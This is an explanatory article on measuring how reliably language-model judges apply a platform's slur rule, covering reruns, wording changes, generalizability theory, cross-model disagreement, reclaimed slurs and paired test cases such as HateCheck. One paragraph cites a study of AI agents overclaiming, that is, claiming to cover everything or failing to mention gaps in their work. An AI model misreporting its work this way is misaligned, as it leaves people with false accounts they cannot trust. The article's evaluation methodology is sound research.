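A run's loading shows how closely its verdicts follow what all the runs have in common. Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and by a common rule of thumb, values above 0.7 are acceptable. At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every model on every benchmark. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this a "facade of reliability".

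Zhu objects that repeating a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise. In a pilot with 20 answers, two rounds of judging produced identical scores, so the coefficient would have been 1 however good the judge was. Platforms also word their instructions differently, and rerunning one wording cannot show how much the choice of wording matters. Zhu proposes having the model judge the same answers under several wordings instead. In simulations, this detected an effect of wording even for a model that always gave the same verdicts when a wording was repeated, although three wordings gave only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

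The two sides agree that a perfect score at temperature zero proves little. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty are right that sampling shows how easily a verdict could have gone the other way. But they treat what the runs share as the "true judgment", when runs of one model also share its recurring mistakes, and runs of the slur filter share only its word list.

Omega also rises with the number of runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.3, omega is about 0.81 for ten runs and 0.98 for a hundred. It describes the pooled result of all the runs, but the decision on a user's post may depend on just one run.

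Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argue that correct labels are often impractical to obtain for complex and subjective tasks. For a rule about slurs, though, a panel can label a few hundred posts and mark the ones that have no clear answer.

### What flips can show

Frequent flips do prove that a model is unreliable on a post, even when the tester has no label for it. If the post has a settled label and only two verdicts are possible, the flip rate is also the lowest possible error rate for those runs. For example, if ten runs produce seven removals and three approvals, at least three of the verdicts are wrong. If the post is indeterminate, it's possible that none of the verdicts are wrong, but users who post the same thing will get different treatment.

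Flips also give some warning of errors on other runs. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers from an 8-billion-parameter model to each question in several medical tests. They measured how well agreement separated right from wrong final answers using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the eight initial answers scored 0.64 to 0.70 on the three main tests.

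Many unanimous answers were still wrong. On the MedQA test, the model gave the same answer all eight times to 59 percent of the questions, and 100 of those 746 answers (13.4 percent) were wrong. If a hospital sent a doctor only the questions with split votes, the doctor would see 41 percent of the questions and none of those 100 errors. The share of unanimous answers that were wrong was 22.3 percent on another test and 79 percent on a set of expert-level questions where the model did barely better than guessing.

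*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied factual questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. A detector that relied on variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for these repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

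Hate speech moderation shows a similar pattern. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three language-model moderators judged Korean posts, and 31 of their 143 unanimous verdicts differed from the majority of three human annotators. The unanimous verdict was wrong for 14 of the 105 posts on which the annotators all agreed, and it differed from the majority for 17 of the 38 on which they split two to one. Some of those 17 posts may have been indeterminate, but that is a less likely explanation for the other 14. A platform that sends only split verdicts to human reviewers should therefore also send them a random sample of the unanimous ones.

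How often a model changes its verdict on a post is only a weak guide to whether people disagree about that post. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared model verdicts with human ratings of 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset. The less a model agreed with itself over ten runs, the more the human annotators tended to disagree, but the correlation was only 0.31. Self-agreement had an AUROC of 0.64 for identifying the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement, slightly better than the 0.61 from asking the model how confident it was.

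Wawer and Chudziak got a better result, 0.72, by giving five copies of the model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and comparing both their verdicts and their written reasons. When all five copies had the same instructions, the method lost its advantage over measuring only how much the reasons differed. They warn that human disagreement can come from missing context or careless rating as well as from a conflict of values, so predicting it well does not explain why a post is hard.

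Flips can also show which line in a rule is unclear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave mixed verdicts on 69 cases, and in 43 of them the disagreement was over whether an AI agent had claimed to cover everything or had failed to mention the gap. If most flips on the slur test involved posts from one friend to another, the rule's writers should start by checking the word "friendly" in clause 4.

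## Varying the wording, the order and the model

Suppose a model allows the history lesson in all ten runs. Someone then changes "Remove" to "Take down" in clause 1 of the rule, and the model removes the post in all ten runs. The rule still allows posts about history, so the verdict depended on something other than the rule's meaning. Rerunning either prompt alone would not have revealed this, because the flip rate would have been zero.

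To catch this, a tester keeps the posts the same, varies parts of the setup that shouldn't affect the verdicts, and counts how many verdicts change. The result matters even to a platform that plans to use a single prompt, because its staff will eventually edit the rule and the provider may update the model.

### What to change

| Change | Example for the slur rule |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Take down any post that aims [slur] at a person or group" in place of clause 1 |
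| Order of the clauses | The three permitted uses first and the ban after them |
| Order of the sample posts | An allowed post first instead of an abusive one |
| Answer format | The letters A and B in place of "remove" and "allow", or the same letters swapped |
| Reasoning | Reasons before the verdict, after it, or not at all |
| Model version | The previous release of the same model |
| Model | A model from another company |

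Layout is also worth varying, since Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can noticeably change a model's output. If reordering the clauses moves the ban, the tester has to correct the clause numbers cited in clause 5, or the rule will change.

Changing the answer format or the reasoning can change more than the rule's wording. For example, a model's reasons can influence its verdict only if they come first. Messing counts two prompts as versions of each other only if they have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One of the five prompts in Messing's multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before giving an answer. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent, even though the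 models had not misread any questions.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) lists output format among the harmless features that paraphrases should vary. Testing format separately is safer, because otherwise a problem with reading the replies can look like a problem with the rule.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

Rewording clause 1 as "Remove posts that insult someone with [slur]" changes the rule, even though it looks like a fair paraphrase. The original clause covers "Love you, you mad [slur]" because the post directs the word at someone, and the verdict then depends on who the writer is. The new wording would allow the post whoever wrote it, because it is not an insult. If a model's verdict on this post changed, the model might simply have followed the new instruction.

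Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before the test begins. For the slur rule, each expert can check the paraphrase clause by clause, trying to think of a post that it would treat differently from the original. The borderline posts are the most likely to reveal a difference. Kishore suggests six to ten approved paraphrases and warns that nearly identical ones will hide a model's sensitivity to wording.

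It also helps to include one version that deliberately changes the rule's meaning. If the tester deletes clause 4, the model should start removing reclaimed posts. If it still allows them, it may be ignoring the rule, and in that case consistent answers across paraphrases don't show that it applies the rule reliably.

### How far small changes move the verdicts

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked four small open models to answer A to flag harmful items and B to leave harmless ones alone. Hu then swapped the letters and, separately, reworded the policy. The table gives some of the results, showing the share of harmless items flagged, followed by the share of harmful items missed.

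| Model and test set | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, requests that can sound dangerous | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday moral judgements | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, everyday moral judgements | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, requests including disguised attacks | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% | 13% / 30% |

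Swapping the letters changed which type of error was more common in four of the 12 combinations of model and test set, and rewording the policy did so in one. This suggests that some models favour a particular letter, much as the models in the study by Norman and colleagues favoured answers in a particular position. When Hu repeated the original test with three random seeds, the error rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, so reruns alone would not have revealed the effect of swapping the letters.

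The paraphrase still halved one model's false alarms, but a fuller prompt may reduce such effects. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20 to 30 percent on average across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3 percent across the full ones. Results were less consistent when the models sorted texts into categories, and some models did worse with full instructions. Adding two examples of each category gave the most dependable improvement. These models were also small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may need less help.

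A prompt containing all five clauses of the slur rule is much closer to a fully specified prompt than a prompt that only asks "Is this hate speech?" Many published figures on sensitivity to wording come from minimal prompts, so they may overstate how much wording matters for a platform with a detailed rule.

### Splitting the variation by source

If a model's verdicts differ between two tests that used different prompts and different runs, the tester needs to know how much of the difference came from each. In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, a "G study" estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and a "D study" uses those estimates to predict how reliable other test designs would be.

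*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied this method to 120 pieces of writing by learners of Chinese, scored by two people and seven AI systems. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining them with the AI scores improved reliability.

For a content rule, the model of one score is:

X = μ + v(p) + v(q) + v(m) + v(pq) + v(pm) + v(qm) + v(pqm) + v(r)

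X is the score one run gives to one post, and μ is the average of all scores. Each v is an amount added to or subtracted from μ because of the post (p), the prompt (q), the model (m), a combination of these, or the run (r). The table explains each term and gives its variance in Kishore's worked example.

| Term | Meaning for the slur rule | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(p) | Some posts get higher scores than others under every prompt and model | 1.089 | 67.5% |
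| v(q) | One prompt is harsher on all posts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| v(m) | One model is harsher on all posts | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| v(pq) | A prompt is harsher on particular posts | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| v(pm) | A model is harsher on particular posts | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| v(qm) | A prompt is harsher with a particular model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| v(pqm) | A prompt and a model together are harsher on particular posts | 0.072 | 4.5% |
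| v(r) | Runs with the same post, prompt and model differ, along with any unexplained error | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Kishore's November 2026 tutorial uses simulated scores, from 0 to 5, for how appropriately 120 learners of English asked a professor for more time. In the simulation, three models score each request five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions, giving 7,200 scores. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so the results show how the method works, not how any real model behaves.

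The generalizability coefficient, G, is the variance between posts as a share of that variance plus error:

G = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + error]

error = σ²(pq)/n(q) + σ²(pm)/n(m) + σ²(pqm)/[n(q) × n(m)] + σ²(r)/[n(q) × n(m) × n(r)]

Here σ² is the variance of a term. The tester averages the scores from n(q) prompts and n(m) models, with n(r) runs of each combination. G is 1 if the average would rank the posts in the same order whichever prompts, models or runs the tester chose.

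### What the worked example shows

Testing only by rerunning each prompt would overstate how reliable these scores are. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 for every combination of prompt and model, with a median of 0.93. But for one run of one prompt on one model, the error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, so G is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74.

The two figures differ because reruns share a prompt and a model. If a model is too harsh on certain posts in every run, alpha counts that harshness as a real difference between the posts. Moving v(pq), v(pm) and v(pqm) from the error to the numerator gives 1.367 / 1.475, which is 0.93 again.

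| Prompts | Models | Runs of each | Calls per item | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Running the same prompt five times raises G only from 0.74 to 0.78, because it reduces v(r) but not the other errors. Running two prompts on each of two models raises G to 0.88 with four calls instead of five.

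The last column gives the dependability coefficient, Φ, which also counts v(q), v(m) and v(qm) as error. These terms measure shifts that raise or lower the scores of all posts together. Such shifts don't affect the ranking, so G leaves them out, but they do affect moderation, because a harsher prompt pushes more posts past the removal threshold. Φ is therefore the relevant coefficient for a platform.

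Three models and four prompts are too few to measure some of these variances well. The 95 percent interval for v(m) runs from 0.020 to 4.136, but the estimates for the larger terms are much more precise.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean the scores are right. Kishore built in a preference for longer answers that all three models shared, which raised the variance between answers and so inflated G. The average of the 12 scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings, but it still favored longer answers more than people did. Comparing the scores with human ratings and answer length revealed this preference. Similarly, if several models misjudged reclaimed slurs in the same way, the coefficient could still be high.

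### When only one model matters

These coefficients treat the models as a sample from all the models a tester might have used. A platform that has already chosen a model doesn't need its verdicts to match those of other models. In that case the model is "fixed", and v(pm) moves from the error to the numerator, because how this model judges particular posts is part of what the tester is measuring. For Kishore's design with four prompts and three models, fixing the models raises G from 0.93 to 0.98.

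With one fixed model, the variances in the example give a G of 0.84 for one run of one prompt. G rises to 0.90 with five runs of that prompt and to 0.96 with one run of each of five prompts, so varying the wording is still the better use of five calls.

If the platform fixes the prompt as well, G returns to 0.93, the same as alpha. That figure correctly measures how repeatable the system is, but we can no longer use it to tell whether the verdicts come from the rule or from one way of phrasing it. The platform will need a new test if it later changes models.

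### Yes-or-no verdicts

Moderation usually produces a verdict instead of a score from 0 to 5. The simplest adaptation is to count "remove" as 1 and "allow" as 0, which makes the variance half the rate at which verdicts disagree. Suppose two runs of the same prompt on one model disagree on 10 percent of posts, and two runs with different wordings disagree on 16 percent. The variance is then 0.05 from runs and 0.08 from runs and wording together, so wording alone adds 0.03.

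With one fixed model, a tester without statistical software can get Φ by running every post once under each wording and calculating Krippendorff's alpha from the results. If the model removes 45 percent of the posts, two unrelated verdicts would disagree 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5 percent of the time. With actual disagreement of 10 percent across reruns and 16 percent across wordings, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.495 = 0.80 across reruns and 1 − 0.16/0.495 = 0.68 across wordings. Apart from a tiny correction for sample size, 0.68 is also Φ for a single call.

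Scoring verdicts as 0 and 1 can make a wording's effect look uneven across posts, because a probability can't rise above 100 percent or fall below zero. Suppose a harsher wording raises the probability of removal from 70 to 84 percent for the birthday greeting and from 40 to 61 percent for the history lesson. For a clear insult, the same wording might raise it only from 99.9 to 99.96 percent. Because of this apparent difference, part of the wording's effect is counted in v(pq).

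A logistic model avoids this by adding the same terms on the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of the probability of removing the post divided by the probability of allowing it. On that scale, the harsher wording adds 0.85 to all three posts, so its effect counts entirely toward v(q). The v(r) term drops out because the logistic model already treats each verdict as a random draw. Messing tried both versions on the multiple-choice test. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance in both, but the share due to prompts rose from 2.7 to 6.1 percent in the logistic version.

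Messing's test of safety ratings used real yes-or-no verdicts, scored as 0 and 1. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using five wordings of the instructions. The table breaks down the uncertainty in the overall share of replies judged safe.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judging model | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
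| Models disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| A wording affecting models differently | 12.4% |
| Wording, averaged over models | under 0.5% |

Wording can matter even though its average effect in the last row is small. If a wording makes one model stricter and another more lenient, the two shifts nearly cancel in the average, but a platform that uses only one of those models still gets the full shift.

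Messing projects that using three wordings and three judging models would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of one wording and one model. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5 percent. These projections apply to an average over many replies. To get the same benefit for users' posts, the platform would have to run several models on every post and combine their verdicts.

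### Seven systems on the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on the same text: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores comments for toxicity.

Each hateful sentence began with "All" or "Some", named one of 125 groups and added a hateful phrase, as in "All [group] are criminals." Most also ended with one of 70 incitements, from "and we need to act now before it's too late" to explicit calls for violence. The groups included religions, races, occupations and political camps, and some of the names were slurs. Using every combination produced 958,500 hateful sentences. (The paper mentions 55 hateful phrases, but this total matches 54 phrases.) Another 378,750 sentences said something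 positive or neutral about the same groups.

Each group appeared in the same set of sentences, so any difference in score between groups had to come from the group's name. The average hate score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

| Hateful sentences about | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
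| "Woke people" | 0.42 (OpenAI's moderation service) | 0.94 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Christians | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.97 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Black people, named with the most severe slur | 0.81 (Perspective) | 1.00 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service) |

For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. The systems agreed most closely on sentences containing a few severe slurs.

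Scores from different companies are not directly comparable, so some of these gaps may not affect verdicts. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything scoring above about 0.40, while Mistral's cut-off was about 0.63. The language models had no single cut-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every hateful sentence containing certain slurs, even at low scores, but flagged sentences about other groups only at higher scores.

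The most relevant sentences for the slur rule are positive ones such as "All [slur] are great people." For racial slurs, particularly those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences average scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them 0.02 to 0.14. A platform that switched from one to the other could reverse its treatment of posts like the birthday greeting without changing its rule.

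Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so each system applied its own standard. The study therefore can't show how far the systems would disagree if given the same detailed rule. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and real posts are more varied than the study's templates.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that changing the prompt might not have helped much. The four language models judged 1,000 sentences under ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech differently, with ten runs of each. Alpha was above 0.9 within each model, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. Each model's verdicts were steadier than those of Hu's small models, which is reassuring if the prompts meant the same thing. If the definitions did differ in meaning, though, some verdicts should have changed, and a model that applies the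 same definition regardless of the prompt may not follow a platform's rule.

### Adding definitions of reclaimed use

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether definitions change verdicts on slurs. They used 300 short texts, each containing one of three slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Members of those communities had labelled the texts. About half came from Twitter and the rest from existing datasets of hateful or toxic language. Eight systems judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Across all three slurs, kappa with the majority human label was between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for chatbot requests, marked every reclaimed use as harmful.

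They then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This changes the rule's content, so verdicts should change too, ideally towards the human labels. Most of the changed verdicts from Gemma 2 moved towards those labels, but most of those from Llama 3.1 and WildChat, another open model, moved away. The models' explanations repeated words from the new definitions whichever verdict they gave, so an explanation that repeats the rule's words is weak evidence that the model applied the rule.

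ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. They attribute the gain to the model becoming less severe overall, since the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the statement partly worked as intended, but a platform using the statement would probably also miss more abuse.

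Even capable models may disagree about a post because the rule doesn't settle how to label it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for using models to label text, recommends revisiting the rubric when models keep disagreeing. For the slur rule, the tester can give the panel the posts on which the models keep disagreeing, along with some on which they all agree, in case they all made the same mistake.

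### Conclusions that change with the setup

Wording and model choice can also change the conclusions a platform draws from a model's verdicts. Suppose a platform wants to know whether abusive slurs are more common in replies to women than in replies to men. It has a model label thousands of replies and compares the two groups. If the model makes errors more often in one group, the platform may see a false difference or miss a real one.

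Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, including three on hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, using both the human labels and the models' labels.

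Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion than the human labels about 31 percent of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26 percent of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. Errors were most common when a result was close to the cut-off for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion.

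Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for about 70 percent of them.

Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation their analysis could explain. This doesn't show that wording is harmless, because the analysis covered only how detailed the prompt was and whether it included examples, not how it was phrased. They also counted labelling accuracy as a separate factor, so the prompt's share excludes any effect it had by changing accuracy.

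They recommend registering every model and prompt in advance and reporting the results for all of them. Otherwise, even an honest tester can overstate how well a rule works. Suppose ten wordings are equally good, and the tester runs each once on the same 240 posts. If run-to-run variation gives each score a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest-scoring wording will look about 2.2 points better than it is. The tester should therefore use the practice posts to choose a wording, measure it on the test set, and publish the highest and lowest error rates among the other approved wordings.

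## Paired cases that separate slur use from discussion

A model that answers "allow" to every post passes any test that changes only the run, the wording or the order of the clauses, because its verdicts don't depend on the post. To catch such a model, a tester has to change only the feature that the rule depends on and check that the verdict changes too.

Paired cases are two posts that differ only in whether they use a slur or discuss it. The 240 test posts already include both abuse and quotation, but those posts also differ in many other ways. If a model removes "Nobody wants you here, [slur]" and allows the post about the coach, it may have recognised that the second post reports someone else's words, or it may have reacted to the calmer tone.

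A system can score well on unpaired posts by using simple cues. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed uses of LGBTQ-related terms in Italian, Spanish and English posts. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) describes a system that came second on the Italian posts using little more than the frequencies of words and letter sequences, with an F1 score of 0.90 averaged over the two classes. This worked because some slurs appeared only in reclaimed uses, while "trans" appeared in 451 non-reclaimed posts and only 5 reclaimed ones. A system could therefore score well by learning which word goes with which label, but this method fails when both posts in a pair contain the same slur.

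### Four pairs for the slur rule

| What changes | Remove | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| Whose insult it is | Go back where you came from, [slur]. | He told me go back where you came from, [slur]. |
| The writer's view of a quotation | My grandad used to say "never trust a [slur]". Wise man. | My grandad used to say "never trust a [slur]". Cruel man. |
| Who applies the word | I'd list the families on this street as [slur]s. | The 1920 census listed the families on this street as [slur]s. |
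| The writer's own group | Love you, you mad [slur]. From your only friend who isn't one. | Love you, you mad [slur]. From a fellow [slur]. |

Adding "He told me" turns an insult into a report, which clause 2 allows even without quotation marks. Both posts about the grandfather have quotation marks, but the writer who adds "Wise man" uses the quotation to abuse the group, so that post loses its protection under clause 5. A model that judged posts by their quotation marks would give the same verdict to both versions within each of the four pairs.

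The two messages to a friend are equally affectionate, to test whether the model applies clause 4, which protects friendly use only by members of the group. A model that allows both may be judging friendliness instead. If the platform would rather leave both up, it should change the rule.

The edits should be small, but they shouldn't all change the text in the same way. Turning abuse into a report usually adds words, so the allowed version will tend to be longer unless the tester balances the set. Chen and colleagues found a similar length cue in RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for testing automated graders. Its makers had limited the length of the better answers so that graders couldn't succeed by preferring longer ones. As a result, the shorter answer was the better one in 59.7 percent of the pairs.

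People also need to check that each edit does what its writer intended. When three annotators checked the edits from a test by Chen and colleagues, a majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change a claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. Some edits failed because they added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. Adding "as everyone knows" to the post about the census could likewise suggest that the writer agrees with the label. For the slur rule, the panel can label the two versions as separate posts, mixed in with others, and the tester can keep only the pairs whose settled labels differ.

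### Scoring by pair

A pair counts as right only if the model removes the forbidden version and allows the other one.

| System | Posts right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Removes everything | 50% | 0% |
| Allows everything | 50% | 0% |
| Allows posts with quotation marks and removes the rest | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each post | 50% on average | 25% on average |
| Applies the rule correctly | 100% | 100% |

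The pairs a model gets wrong show what kind of mistake it makes. If it removes both versions, it is probably reacting to the slur itself. If it allows both, a friendly tone or a mention of someone else may be enough to make it allow abuse. If it often reverses the two verdicts, the tester should check for swapped labels or a fault in the software that reads the replies.

Many studies report how a system did on forbidden posts and on allowed posts, but not on pairs. If the posts match up one to one, those two figures still limit the pair score:

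lowest possible pair score = share of forbidden posts removed + share of allowed posts left up − 1

highest possible pair score = the smaller of the two shares

A model that removes 80 percent of the forbidden versions and leaves up 90 percent of the allowed ones gets both posts right in between 70 and 80 percent of pairs. The sum of the two shares is useful even when the posts aren't paired. A system that removed a random 30 percent of posts would catch 30 percent of the forbidden ones and leave up 70 percent of the allowed ones. The shares would add up to 100 percent whatever percentage it removed. A sum of 100 percent or less therefore means the system does no better than random removal at telling the two kinds apart.

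The model should judge each version in a separate run. Seeing both in one prompt could help it infer the answer from the contrast, and users' posts don't arrive in pairs. With repeated runs, the pair score is the chance that both verdicts are right. If a model removes the outsider's message in 90 percent of runs and allows the group member's in 70 percent, the pair score is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. Each pair counts as one case when calculating the standard error, so 40 pairs give a sample size of 40.

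### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate speech. They interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems flagged people for quoting abuse to call it out. The researchers then wrote 29 tests, 18 of hateful posts and 11 of harmless ones, and built each harmless post as a contrast to a hateful one with as few changes as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants". Five people labelled every post. The researchers dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other posts built from the same templates, which left 3,728 posts.

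They tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets. They also tested Google's Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table shows the share of posts each system judged correctly.

| Posts | BERT, first set of tweets | BERT, second set of tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful posts | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
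| All harmless posts | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Condemnations that quote hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

SiftNinja allows almost everything. On a platform where 95 percent of posts were harmless, it would be about 83 percent accurate at the same rates, despite missing 91 percent of the hateful posts. Röttger and colleagues did not score by pair, but at these rates SiftNinja could have classified both posts correctly in at most 9 percent of matched pairs.

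Taken together, the two rows show that none of the four systems separated hateful from reclaimed slurs better than random flagging would have. For each system, the share of hateful slurs it caught and the share of reclaimed slurs it allowed add up to less than 100 percent, which is the total expected from random flagging.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness, so a good score would have proved less than these bad ones do. The posts are short and invented, and the researchers left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A model could pass all four pairs in the slur table and still fail on a long, sarcastic post.

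Pairs about slurs are also hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A platform therefore needs speakers of each language to write new pairs.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) includes newer models in its tests of Southeast Asian languages. In Tamil, a version of Gemini detected 75 percent of the hateful posts that used slurs, OpenAI's o3 detected 25 percent, and a DeepSeek model detected none. On hateful posts with ordinary swear words, the same models detected 100, 92 and 51 percent. But the test probably contained only eight posts with slurs, since every result for them is a multiple of one eighth.

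### Whether judges notice the change that matters

The pair score needs a companion test. A model that changed its verdict after any edit would look responsive, even if it also reacted to an edit that replaced "street" with "road" in the post about the census. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study that measures both responses:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

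R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

The researchers prove that neither figure limits the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 100 percent and an R of zero. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores. Averaging S and R would give both judges 50 percent, so they report the two figures separately.

Their test concerned scientific claims rather than content rules. Seven models judged whether a sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Some edits widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened it, for instance by deleting "may". The models gave grades, and the researchers set a cut-off for each model so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90 percent of the harmless edits.

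On average, the models' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 percent of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1 percent of meaningful edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3 percent. The models changed their verdicts after 44.5 percent of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, but after only 21.0 percent of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

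The cut-offs partly explain the low figures. A more sensitive cut-off would have caught more of the meaningful edits, but also more of the harmless ones. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and judging whether a claim goes beyond its evidence may be harder than judging whether a grandfather was wise or cruel. So the 31.9 percent figure doesn't predict how a model will do on slurs, but it shows that models can ignore most harmless edits while missing most of the changes they are supposed to detect.

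For the slur rule, each pair can have a third version with a harmless edit, such as a different street or relative. The model should give this version the same verdict as the post it came from.

### GPT-4 and counterspeech

Gligorić and colleagues ran the best-known test of use and mention in moderation. They paired hateful posts with replies that people had written to counter them. In one pair, the post says that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats those words to explain that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the strongest model it covered was GPT-4.

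They first asked the models whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies and made the reverse mistake on 4.4 percent of the hateful posts. When they then asked whether each text was hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the replies and caught 80.0 percent of the hateful posts. If the texts were matched pairs, these last two rates would give a pair score between 71 and 80 percent.

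The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through the prompt. They defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and asked the model to reason step by step.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With the instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% |
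| With instruction, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

Among 1,000 replies and 1,000 hateful posts, the full prompt would prevent about 73 false removals but miss about 24 more hateful posts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of post is and how much harm each error does.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 percent of replies with quotation marks and 7 percent of those without, although these percentages appear to represent only two of 7 replies and six of 83. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that this is because people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. A minimal pair could test this by keeping the words and removing only the quotation marks.

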